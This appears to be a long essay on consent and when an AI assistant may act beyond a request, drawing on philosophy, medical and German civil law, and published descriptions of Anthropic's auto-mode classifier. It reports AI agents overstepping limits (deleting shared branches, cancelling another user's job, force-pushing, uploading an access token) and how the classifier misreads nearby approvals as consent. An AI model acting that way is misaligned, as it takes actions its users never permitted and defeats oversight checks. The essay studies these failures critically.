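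### What developers tell their models

Some of the general rules AI companies publish for their models' behaviour concern going beyond a request. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude finds others, it should point them out but need not fix them.

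In the bug example, the assistant can mention the other bugs because pointing something out hardly needs permission. The programmer loses nothing by hearing about them and can then decide what to do. The organiser's assistant could likewise have told her that two volunteers might be willing to swap. This is less useful to someone who doesn't want to deal with the matter at all, but it leaves the decision with her.

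Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has required a model working largely independently to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope should specify which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, which data and systems it may use, and when it must stop and ask. For side effects, it should set spending limits and cover messages to other people. Such an agreement would have settled whether Muse could give out Robb's address.

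But most people don't write anything so detailed before selling a keyboard. The Model Spec also allows a product's features to set the scope, in which case the company has drawn the boundary and the user may not know where it is. If a screen states that Muse will give Robb's address to any buyer who agrees a price, and he switches that feature on, he has consented to it. A boundary that appears only in the company's internal design can't show what he permitted, because it isn't evidence available to both sides.

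### How an automatic check reads consent

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Several incidents happened because a model took initiative that its user had not intended. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster, and in another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the classifier behind auto mode decides whether a user has authorised an action.

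The classifier receives only the user's messages and Claude Code's proposed actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's own text because it might include a persuasive rationalisation, such as a claim that the user had "implicitly approved" the step earlier. This is a good way for a person or a program to judge consent, because what the user wrote is evidence of what she permitted, while the agent's interpretation of it is not.

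Anthropic also instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. Two examples adapted from the company's log illustrate this rule.

In the first, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it can exist on the programmer's own machine, a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out the ones matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The classifier would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

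In the second case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent looked through the cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user clearly wanted a job cancelled, but she had authorised the agent to cancel only one particular job, and it guessed which one. The job it chose could have belonged to someone else, so she may not have been able to permit its deletion.

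In practice, the rule is closer to section 2.02 than it sounds. It sounds far stricter because choosing the means is most of what human agents do. But Claude Code can read files, and edit those in the project folder, without involving the classifier, partly because a programmer can review such edits afterwards. The classifier also allows some routine steps that would otherwise break its rules, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. So the strict reading applies mainly to steps that could do real damage. The woman's friend could sensibly follow the same policy, using the tap freely and ringing her about the credit card.

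Anthropic tested the system on two sets of real actions. The first contained 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, of which the system wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. The second contained 52 actions in which an agent had overreached, collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The system let through 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

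The 17% miss rate is partly the result of a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The classifier's first stage, a quick filter, missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but stopped 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage, which spends longer on the actions the filter stopped, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but also released some of the overreaching actions. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, while a miss lets the agent do something its user never permitted. But people might switch off a check that stopped one ordinary action in twelve. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action themselves.

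In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly took something the user had said as consent to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a shared project). The agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier work, and the classifier treated the user's request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether it covers everything the action will affect. The company tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

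Nearby approvals are misleading because they come from the right person, are often recent, and concern the same piece of work. They may even be good evidence that the person would agree to the further step. But the woman's request about her plants was sincere, recent and closely connected with the irrigation system, and it did not cover buying one.

### Approvals that outlast their context

An approval can also cover the right action but be out of date. In March, a programmer lets her agent empty a folder of temporary files whenever it needs space. By October, a colleague has started keeping the only copy of a client's data there, and the agent empties the folder again with the same command. Her approval is out of date because she gave it for deleting files nobody needed.

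*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that approvals can persist across tasks and sessions, letting later actions go ahead without a new request.

The choices a user sees on the screen seldom make clear what an earlier permission covers. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Some of the proposals offer fixed choices like those on a phone, such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". "Always" is clear about time but doesn't specify what else has to stay the same for the permission to apply. A user who picks it late at night to stop an agent interrupting her may mean it only for the current task.

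Research suggests that many programmers tie their permissions to a task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 81.3% were more likely to grant one if the access it gave was clearly limited. One interviewee described approving an action and then finding that the agent did something different from what they expected. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and that they avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

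The survey asked how people respond to new requests, not what they think their old approvals still cover, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts and social media. Still, if Dougherty is right about scope, findings like these affect how an assistant should interpret "Always". When people generally give permission with a specific task in mind, and developers know this, an approval given during one task is weak evidence of permission for the next.

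Human agents have to consider whether their authority has lapsed. Under section 2.02, an agent's authority depends on what he reasonably understands when he decides how to act, so he can't rely on an earlier understanding that is no longer reasonable. Under section 3.09, his authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to his acting for her. OpenAI's Model Spec is blunter and requires every scope of autonomy to have a time limit, after which the model must stop unless somebody authorises it again.

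A time limit on permission is easier to build than a test of changed circumstances, but it can end permission too early or too late. Someone who tells her assistant to pay the gas bill every month doesn't want to confirm each payment, and her permission may still be valid after three years. But the assistant should ask her before paying if the bill jumps from £80 to £800 or she has moved house, even if this happens in the second month.

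A user can withdraw a standing permission at any time, but only if she remembers giving it. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they examined let users change their earlier choices, while few of the academic proposals did. A list of current permissions, showing when and for what task she gave each one, would help her more than switches alone. It would also give the assistant better evidence of what she meant.

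Refusals have a scope too. Suppose a user tells her assistant not to email a supplier about a late delivery, and it phones him instead. The call might be acceptable if she objected to the wording of the email, but if she didn't want anyone to chase him, her refusal covered the call as well. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools let people say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Where a tool doesn't offer that choice, the assistant has no permission to phone, because refusing an email is not consenting to a call.

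## Whether it matters that someone would have agreed

The man whose assistant cancelled his language course got no notice that would have given him a chance to object. Suppose he also never turned on a feature for cancelling subscriptions and never told the assistant to cut his spending. The only remaining way to defend the cancellation on the ground of consent is to claim that he would have agreed if the assistant had asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, which is consent that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. Simmons holds that attitudes that would lead someone to consent only imply consent, but a person can accept this and still think that those attitudes justify the act.

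### The patient and the bridge

The idea is easiest to believe in medical emergencies. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for this. She hasn't consented and can't, but she surely would have if she had been conscious, and perhaps that is enough to let the doctor go ahead.

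In another of Enoch's cases, you are about to step onto a bridge that you don't know is unstable. A bystander knows, but you share no language and an interpreter will take time to arrive, so he physically holds you back. Unlike the patient, who merely fails to consent, you are refusing, perhaps loudly. But if you had known the bridge was unstable, you would have agreed to his help or changed your route.

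Enoch's last example is the state. Many citizens never agreed to be governed, but some philosophers argue that they would have agreed if they had been rational, and that this makes the state's authority legitimate. The three examples therefore ask what the patient would have agreed to if awake, the walker if informed and the citizen if rational. In each case it seems natural to bring up this hypothetical agreement, but it is hard to explain why it should count.

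### A power that nobody used

One objection follows directly from what consent is:

1. Consent changes what others may do because the person who consents exercises a normative power.
2. A power has its effect only when somebody exercises it.
3. A person who would have consented has not exercised hers.

So hypothetical consent can't do what actual consent does, just as an athlete who would have won in better weather doesn't get the medal.

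The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection famous in a reply to Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them under fair conditions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls this the "standard indictment" and gives an example. If she promises a man $25 for weeding her garden and he weeds it, he has a right to the money. If he weeds it without asking and tells her afterwards that she would have agreed to pay $25, he has no right to collect it, even if that is true.

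Dworkin also pointed out that there must be reasons why a person would have agreed. Perhaps the garden was a mess and $25 was a bargain. Those may be good reasons for her to pay, but the man could have cited them without mentioning her agreement.

### Whether her reasons do all the work

That remark leads to a separate objection. The unconscious patient would presumably consent because she wants to live, fears death, and cares about people and projects that she would otherwise lose. These already look like reasons enough to give her the blood. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Thomas Hill are among the philosophers who have argued along these lines, and Enoch puts the thought into a more exact form, the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs as follows:

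1. The doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. The patient would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. "In virtue of" is transitive, meaning that if A holds in virtue of B, and B holds in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore the doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore the patient's hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

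Premise 2 is hard to deny, because then nothing would explain why she would consent. We imagine her awake, rather than in some other situation, because she could then respond to her reasons. Premise 3 also seems hard to deny without some account of why the relation should fail to carry over. A more promising objection is that "in virtue of" changes its meaning between the premises. Suppose she would accept the blood only because she believes it will make her young again. That belief would cause her consent, but it is no reason to treat her, so the argument would rest on a confusion between what causes consent and what justifies the transfusion. Enoch mostly sets this objection aside, since people often would consent for good reasons, and the argument still works in those cases.

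Someone might accept the conclusion and still give hypothetical consent a smaller role, as evidence that an act is right. A Christian can ask what Jesus would do without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Dougherty suggested to Enoch that low-stakes cases may work this way. If a passenger is asleep when the train reaches its last stop, you may touch him gently to wake him, and he would plausibly agree to it. Perhaps his likely agreement is only evidence that waking him is right. Enoch allows this but thinks that we usually want hypothetical consent to be more than evidence, as we do with the patient.

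Together, the two objections form a dilemma, which Enoch builds on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between theories that value consent because it engages a person's will and those that value it because it shows she has good reasons. If the doctor appeals to the patient's will, one can object that it would have been engaged but wasn't. If he appeals to her reasons, he can rely on them directly, without invoking her consent. To escape the dilemma, he has to show that what she would have said reflects something about her actual will, without pretending that she has exercised it.

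### Different reasons, same permission

Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument up to step 4 but rejects the move to step 5, using an analogy from the philosophy of science. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biologist wants to explain what the substance does in a cell, its solubility may be a better explanation than its particular structure, because any of the other structures would have had the same effect. Solubility explains the result even though it depends entirely on the structure.

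The patient might have agreed out of fear of death, blind obedience to doctors, love of life, a sense of duty to her family or a wish to finish her philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in roughly all and only the cases in which she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then the doctor needs to know whether she would have agreed, but not why. We already treat actual consent this way. A surgeon whose patient has agreed to a knee operation doesn't usually need to know whether the patient wants to play football again or only to please his wife.

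This reply shows how hypothetical consent could matter, but not that it does. To show that it does, Enoch compares the first patient with another who arrives unconscious. She is a Christian Scientist, and Enoch stipulates that her religion commits her to refusing blood. She has just as much to gain from living as the first patient, so if only the patients' interests counted, the doctor would have the same reasons in both cases. But Enoch is sure that there is some moral difference between the cases, even if it isn't enough to make one transfusion permissible and the other not.

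Thomson suggested that if the doctor should withhold the transfusion, it is because receiving it would be bad for the Christian Scientist. Enoch answers that she might admit that surviving would be good for her, all things considered, and still believe that she must not accept blood. The doctor presumably thinks her doctrine is false and so has no reason to follow it, but he does have a reason to care that she holds it.

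Enoch answers Dworkin's objection with a test. Something hypothetical can legitimately replace something actual if it serves the concern that made the actual thing matter. Hypothetical water fails the test because it cannot quench our thirst, which is why we look for water. But a philosopher who thinks that being red is a matter of looking red may be entitled to say that a tomato in a dark cellar is red because it would look red in daylight, depending on why she tied colours to appearances. To apply the test to consent, we have to know why actual consent matters, and Enoch doubts that there is one answer for every context.

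### Five patients

Enoch looks for part of the answer by comparing people who refuse a transfusion on religious grounds with people who refuse one because they are anxious about needles.

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses because of her religion | Not sure, but treating her is the more serious matter of the two conscious cases |
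| Conscious anxious patient | Refuses because of his fear of needles | Treating him may be permissible |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse because of her religion | Treating her is at least more problematic than treating the other unconscious patients |
| Unconscious anxious patient | Would refuse because of his fear of needles | Treating him is permissible, perhaps required |
| Ordinary unconscious patient | Would gladly agree | Treating her is permissible, perhaps required |

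The surprising judgement is about the unconscious anxious patient, whom Enoch would treat even though the patient would refuse if he woke up. What a patient would say if conscious therefore can't explain why his case differs from the unconscious Christian Scientist's, because she would refuse too. What they would say if rational can't explain it either, because the difference remains even if we suppose that a rational version of him would not fear needles and a rational version of her would not have her religion.

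He might be relieved afterwards, and she could be quite content too, since her religion might forbid her to accept blood but not regard having received it as a misfortune. If both would instead be distressed to find out, Enoch thinks it would be much less bad to hide the transfusion from him than from her.

Enoch explains that her commitment is deep and his is superficial. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's work on the desires people have about their own desires. The Christian Scientist doesn't want blood, and she also wants to be someone who refuses it. Her religion is part of how she thinks of herself. The anxious man doesn't want the needle, but he would probably like to be rid of the fear, and he may hope that his love of life will win. Giving him the transfusion frustrates a desire he doesn't identify with, while giving it to her attacks something close to her sense of who she is.

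This also explains why unconsciousness matters much more in his case than in hers. Once he passes out, nobody has to hold him down while he protests, which for Enoch was most of the problem. But her commitment is just as much hers while she is unconscious.

If the depth of a patient's commitments explains the cases, however, those commitments may be the whole explanation, and hypothetical consent may again add nothing. Enoch replies that it still makes no difference which particular commitment the patient has. A Jehovah's Witness would refuse for other reasons, and the doctor would owe her the same respect. Such patients are alike in that each would act on a deep commitment of her own. On this view, treating people as their deep commitments require is very close to treating them as they would agree to be treated, as long as we imagine conditions that bring out the desires they identify with.

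Another of Enoch's cases shows that the two accounts, though very close, are not identical. A Christian Scientist is as devout as any other, but he would lose his nerve at the prospect of death and ask for blood. If he is conscious and asks for it, Enoch thinks the doctor clearly should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion, but the answer he would have given counts in favour. Enoch isn't sure what to say about this case, and suggests that it differs from both the steadfast believer's and the non-believer's, which would mean that both the commitments and the answer matter. Pressed to choose between the two accounts, he is tempted to say he no longer cares which is right.

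Someone building an assistant does have to distinguish between predicting what a person would answer and working out which of his desires he stands behind. A long record of what he clicks, buys and puts off is good evidence of the answer he would give on an ordinary evening, but much poorer evidence of which of those habits he wishes he could break. For the man who is afraid of needles, following his likely answer and following the desire he stands behind would lead to opposite decisions.

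### Having the final say

The patient cases concern only one of two things that people may mean by autonomy. Enoch calls it nonalienation, which means that one's life fits one's own deep commitments. He calls the other sovereignty, which means having the final say about something that is one's own to decide. In his example, his daughter holds on to the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern but sometimes insists, because it is his body and his life and he would like the salt. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy by denying him the final say, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake.

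Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes how an intervention can fit a person's commitments and still infringe her sovereignty. If a well-meaning friend stops a weak-willed person, his life may fit his commitments better than it would have otherwise, but the friend has still overruled him. Similarly, a government may infringe a citizen's sovereignty by imposing a policy without asking her, even if the policy agrees with everything she believes in.

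Enoch uses this distinction to apply the test for going hypothetical. Where actual consent matters for the sake of nonalienation, hypothetical consent can sometimes take its place. Treatment fits the ordinary patient's commitments but not the Christian Scientist's. Where actual consent matters for the sake of sovereignty, hypothetical consent cannot replace it. If the salt is his decision and he has asked for it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided otherwise in some other state of mind. Dworkin was therefore right about sovereignty, but where nonalienation is at stake, people are right to feel that the unconscious patient's likely answer must count for something.

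Sex is the clearest case in which sovereignty dominates. If someone has said no, no claim that she would have agreed under other conditions makes it permissible to go ahead. Enoch thinks much the same of political authority. A dictatorship whose laws suited everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that attempts to base a state's authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

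Enoch allows that respecting someone's sovereignty may require a little interpretation. If a composer has left an obvious slip in a score, a performer who corrects it may be respecting her decision about the music. But if she tells him she meant the note as written, he can't claim to be respecting her sovereignty by playing a different one.

Enoch's account of the patients depends on sovereignty mattering less, or differently, once someone is unconscious, which is open to doubt. One reason to value making our own choices is that it lets us shape our own lives. A doctor who correctly works out what the patient would have chosen gives her that result, but she has had no part in choosing it. Enoch can reply that she couldn't have had a part in it anyway, and that a treatment she would have hated would be worse. That seems right, but it shows only that following her likely choice is the better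 of two options when she can't speak, and gives no support to doing the same when she can.

The approach also assumes that consent matters because autonomy does. Enoch notes that the philosopher Healey has questioned this. If Healey is right, the test for relying on hypothetical consent might give different results, since it depends on what actual consent is for. Enoch adds that consent might keep some of its importance even where no value of autonomy is at stake, for example because it has come to symbolise autonomy.

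### What a person's own reasons allow others to do

Stark defends a different use of hypothetical consent. She discusses theories, such as Scanlon's, that justify moral or political principles by showing that suitably idealised people would choose them. She thinks hypothetical consent should be used to show that a person has a reason to follow a principle of her own accord, but that critics such as Dworkin assume it is meant to replace actual consent. It doesn't matter that nobody actually agreed not to hurt people, because hardly anyone thinks such an agreement is the only reason we must refrain from it.

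In Stark's view, however, anyone who appeals to consent to justify forcing a person to comply needs that person's actual consent. She gives the example of a woman who has excellent reasons to have surgery and might recognise them on reflection. If surgeons operate on her against her will, she still has not undergone it voluntarily.

On Stark's view, the owner of the weeded garden may well have a reason to give the gardener something if $25 was a fair price and she is pleased with the result. He can point this out and hope she does, but he can't take the money from her purse.

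Enoch places Stark among those who think that a person's hypothetical consent affects her own reasons for acting but not, at least directly, how others may treat her. His example of an unconscious Christian Scientist is a good counterexample to the general version of that view. She can't act on any reasons, yet the fact that she would refuse treatment still seems to give the doctor a reason to hesitate. But Stark was writing about principles for whole societies and may not need to deny this. They agree on what matters most for anyone who acts unasked. Enoch denies that what someone would have decided can replace a decision that is hers to make, and Stark denies that hypothetical consent entitles others to impose what she would have agreed to.

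### The language course again

Suppose the man would have said yes to cancelling his course. On Stark's view, this shows that he has a reason to cancel it, and the assistant can tell him so. He can then end the subscription himself, or tell the assistant to.

The assistant can't tell from his bank statements whether the cancellation alienates him. If he signed up on a whim during a sale, cancelling probably leaves his deep commitments untouched. But he might have started learning Portuguese when his son married a woman from Porto, and have kept paying because he can't bear to admit that he has given up. If the assistant had asked him on a tired Tuesday evening, he would probably have told it to cancel, and might well have regretted it by the weekend. Like the believer who loses his nerve, he would have agreed to something that goes against his own commitment, in this case to being able to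 talk to his son's new family.

Even if none of that is true, the money and the contract are his, so he should have the final say. He was awake and a message would have reached him. By cancelling first, the assistant left him at most a chance to reverse its decision, perhaps at a higher price than before.

A talk handout titled *Rights and Wronging* explicitly limits the role of hypothetical consent to cases where nobody can reasonably ask for actual consent, meaning that asking would be impermissible or would burden either side too much. If a patient is conscious, informed and free to decide, and asking her would be no burden, a doctor who doesn't ask has no authorisation to give her blood. The man with the language course is in her position, because the assistant could have asked him a one-sentence question that he could answer in one word.

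The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil gives the example of a colleague who is away from his office. He would gladly lend you a book from his shelf if you asked, but he would resent it if you took the book without asking. Both attitudes are stable, and they don't contradict each other. Someone who considers only what he would say if asked will conclude that it is fine to take the book, and will be wrong about how he wants people to treat his things. Enoch suggests that in such cases we may need to consider what an ideal adviser, looking after the colleague as he actually is, would recommend. An adviser who knew that he resents unasked borrowing would presumably tell you to leave the book. Many users may feel the same way about their subscriptions as the colleague does about his books.

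His hypothetical consent still matters because, as Enoch stresses, something can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Cancelling a course he would have dropped anyway is a smaller wrong than cancelling one he would have fought to keep, and he may reasonably not mind. The passenger asleep on the train shows that likely agreement can sometimes be enough in small matters. But nobody can ask the passenger whether he wants to be woken without waking him, and he is about to be stuck on an empty train. The assistant could have asked before cancelling the course, and nothing urgent required it to act.

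Tests on AI models suggest that an assistant can ask the questions it needs to respect its user's sovereignty without asking a great many others. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) measures whether personal agents act for their users when they work through platforms whose interests differ from the users', and distinguishes the questions a faithful agent must ask from those it should not. Among 17 open-weight models, the more faithful ones were also the least intrusive. The users in these tests were synthetic, so we can't infer much about how much real people will put up with.

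### Awake, informed, rational

The claim "he would have agreed" is incomplete without the condition under which he would have agreed, and the conditions in Enoch's opening examples differ greatly in how much they change about the person.

When we imagine the patient awake, we change almost nothing about her. She keeps her beliefs, her values, and even her fears, and gains only the ability to answer. The doctor has to use his judgement and may be wrong about what she would say, but he is trying to report her view. For the man with the language course, we only have to imagine that someone asks him. He is already awake, so the assistant can send him a message and ask.

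Asking what a person would agree to if he were informed means imagining him with different beliefs, and someone has to decide which ones. This is simple in the bridge case because only one fact matters, and we can safely assume that the walker wants to reach the other side alive. The bystander also needs to hold him only until the interpreter arrives, after which the walker can decide for himself. In the course case, the assistant would have to choose among many facts. It could imagine telling the subscriber that he has paid $98 over seven months for nothing, that new subscribers now pay $22 a month, or that plenty of people go back to a language after a long break. All of this may be true, but his answer might depend on which parts he heard. By choosing the facts, the assistant would partly choose his answer, even if it had no wish to mislead anyone.

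Supposing that he is rational changes how he weighs what he knows. Some philosophers mean by this only that he takes effective means to his own ends, so his ends remain his own. But an assistant could easily mean more, and reason that this man would cancel if he were rational because no rational person pays for a course he doesn't use. It would then be attributing its own opinion of the subscription to an improved version of its user. As Enoch recognises, the Transitivity Argument is most dangerous here, because anyone who asks what a person would accept if he responded properly to reasons is already asking about the reasons. The condition also removes what Enoch wants to protect in the Christian Scientist, if a rational version of her would not have her religion. David Estlund's theory of "normative consent" goes further, since it treats a refusal as null if refusing would be wrong, as *Normative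 consent and authority* explains.

The conditions also differ in whether the person can show that the assistant is wrong. If the assistant believes that the man would agree if it asked, he can prove it wrong by saying no. If it believes that he would agree once he knew the facts, it can tell him the facts, and he can still say no. But if it believes that he would agree if he were rational, it can take his refusal as another sign that he isn't, and nothing he says will count against its belief.

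## Acting for someone who cannot be asked

Unlike the man with the language course, the woman under general anaesthetic cannot answer a message. Doctors, neighbours and relatives often have to act for people in her position, and the law has fairly detailed rules about when they may do so without consent. An assistant that freezes the woman's bank account while she is unconscious needs the same kind of justification.

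### Emergency treatment

On 30 June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, unconscious and bleeding heavily after a head-on collision that killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse on which Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood "under any circumstances". The doctor on duty, David Shulman, knew about the card but gave her transfusions when her condition worsened. She recovered, sued him for battery and won $20,000. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990).

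Without the card, Justice Robins wrote, Shulman would undoubtedly have been entitled to give her blood. Robins quoted a standard textbook on when a doctor may treat without consent:

- The patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
- Waiting for valid consent would apparently expose her to death or serious injury.
- A reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

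Lawyers have often explained this rule by saying that the patient gives "implied consent". Robins thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act without consent. The English judge Lord Goff similarly doubted that implied consent explains why people may touch one another in everyday life. He called that explanation "artificial", because it is hard to attribute consent to people who cannot give it (quoted in Australian Emergency Law, 2021).

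The patient's likely wishes matter even when the doctor acts from necessity. Necessity only explains why he may act before anyone can ask her. He is still acting for her, on the assumption that she would want the help, and a known refusal removes that assumption. Enoch was unsure how to treat some unconscious believers, but the Ontario judges had no such doubt because they had a signed refusal in front of them.

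Shulman argued that the card might not express the patient's current wishes. She might have left her religion, signed under pressure from her family, or not understood the risks. She might also have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die. The court found no evidence for any of this and took her still carrying the card as a sign that she still meant it. Anyone can raise such doubts about any advance refusal, so if doubts were enough to override one, no advance refusal would bind. Likewise, if a user wrote in January that an assistant must never move her money, the assistant needs evidence that she herself has changed her mind before it does so, not just a general theory about how people change.

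Someone who can still decide keeps the right to refuse, even in an emergency. In March 1990 Catherine Shine, who was 29, went to Massachusetts General Hospital with a severe asthma attack. She had agreed only to oxygen, but a doctor, Jose Vega, decided she needed a breathing tube. She objected and ran for the exit. Staff caught her and strapped her down, and about 45 minutes later Vega began the procedure. Two years later she refused to go to hospital during another attack, and died. Her father blamed the fear the first visit had left her with.

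In *Shine v. Vega* (1999), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts held that a doctor may treat a patient without consent in an emergency only if the patient is incapable of consenting and there is no time to get a relative's consent. It ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that patients have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency. The court added that refusing life-saving treatment may be evidence that a patient is not competent, but is not enough on its own to show it.

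Doctors can also abuse the exception by waiting until a patient who has refused treatment is unconscious, then treating her. LSU Law's *Refusal of Care* calls this battery and says a doctor who disagrees with a refusal should contest it when the patient makes it. Patients who are permanently unable to consent need a legal guardian, and a companion page, LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception*, warns against using the exception for their routine care.

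### A burst pipe and an absent owner

Roman lawyers developed rules, called *negotiorum gestio* (the management of another's affairs), for people who looked after someone else's property or business without being asked. Jansen (2012) explains in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* that the rules grew out of social duties between close associates. Typical cases included repairing an absent man's dilapidated house and bringing a lawsuit for him.

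The German Civil Code, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, contains a modern version. Suppose Anja is trekking in the Andes and cannot be reached when a pipe bursts in her house in Hamburg. Her neighbour Karl lets himself in, turns off the water and pays a plumber €400.

| Section | Rule | What it means for Karl |
|---|---|---|
| 677 | Act as the owner's interests require, taking account of her real or presumed will | He should have the pipe mended the way she would want |
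| 678 | Anyone who should have realised that she would not want the intervention must pay for the damage it causes, even if he is not otherwise at fault | If she had told him to leave the house to her brother, careful work is no defence |
| 679 | Her contrary will does not count if a duty of hers in the public interest, or a legal duty to maintain someone, would otherwise go unmet | He may secure a wall that is about to fall on the pavement, even if she told him to leave it |
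| 680 | Someone averting imminent danger to her answers only for intent and gross negligence | He need not pay for a tile he cracks while looking for the stopcock |
| 681 | Tell her as soon as appropriate, and await her decision unless delay is dangerous | He may stop the leak but must leave the choice of a new floor to her |
| 683 | He may recover his expenses if the intervention matched her interest and her real or presumed will | She owes him the €400 |

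An older translation of the German Civil Code's *Agency without specific authorisation* uses the phrase "real or presumed will", which makes the order of priority clearer. Karl should follow Anja's actual wishes if he knows them, and presume her wishes only if he doesn't.

Section 681 limits Karl most in practice. He is justified in turning off the water because the house is flooding and he can't reach her. Once the water is off, he still can't reach her, but the flooding has stopped, and a wet floor can usually wait until he gets her on the phone. So he can't use the emergency to justify making all the other decisions that follow a burst pipe.

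From the 18th century, writers on natural law explained the rules as a fictitious contract, in which the owner's presumed consent replaced her agreement. Modern economists describe a hypothetical contract that the two people would have made if it had been practicable to reach each other. According to Jansen, such accounts have always confined the rules to preventing harm, because nobody has to put up with interventions that are "not strictly necessary but merely useful". This limit would exclude much of what AI assistants do unasked, such as switching someone to a cheaper internet contract or tidying an inbox, which is useful but doesn't prevent harm as repairing a burst pipe does.

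Countries that inherited the Roman rules disagree about how generously to treat helpers. Austrian law starts from the principle that interfering in someone else's affairs is normally unlawful. The common law of England and America has no general rule like the Roman one. French and German judges have become more reluctant in recent decades to pay professionals who intervene unasked, partly because some people searched for the heirs of the dead without a mandate and then wanted a fee. A helper who earns money by intervening has an incentive to conclude that people need help. Jansen also notes that some writers would reimburse a helper who made a reasonable mistake about the owner's interests, but that this view has never prevailed, so such a helper generally can't recover his expenses from the owner.

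### What approval afterwards can change

Suppose Karl doesn't wait, and replaces the kitchen floor as well. Anja comes home, loves it and tells him so. Under section 684, if she ratifies what he did, he can claim his expenses as if it had matched her will all along. American agency law goes further and gives a ratified act the legal effects of one authorised from the start, provided the principal knew the material facts when she approved it.

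Anja exercises her normative power when she approves what Karl did. She can agree to bear the cost, give up any claim against him, and keep the floor. She can also tell him to do the same next time, which is consent to something in the future. But she can't make it true that he had her permission when he ordered the floor. The law treats him *as though* he had been authorised, which would be unnecessary if he had been. Karl also had to decide three weeks before she came home, so he couldn't have relied on approval she hadn't yet given.

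Gratitude is even weaker evidence than approval that someone had the right to act. If a man takes his friend's savings from a drawer, bets them on a horse at twenty to one and hands over the winnings, the friend may be overjoyed. But he is grateful for the outcome, and the man still had no right to take the money. The trial judge in Malette v. Shulman thought the transfusions might well have saved Malette's life. Even if she had woken up and thanked Shulman, he would still have overridden a refusal he knew about.

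Anger afterwards doesn't show the act was wrong, either. If Malette had left her card at home and nobody had known her religion, it would have been permissible for Shulman to give her a transfusion, however distressed she was when she found out.

The intervention may also affect how the person later judges it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that what patients report after recovering may differ from what they would have said before, because an illness or its treatment can change them. Patients who die can't report anything. An assistant that judges its unrequested actions by how many users thank it has a milder form of the same problem, since users who never noticed an action won't complain about it.

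### Predicting what a patient would want

Many patients who can't speak have left no card stating their wishes, and their families and doctors often have days rather than minutes to decide. The usual standard is "substituted judgment", under which someone tries to make the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should follow that decision. The factual question is hard even for those who know the patient best.

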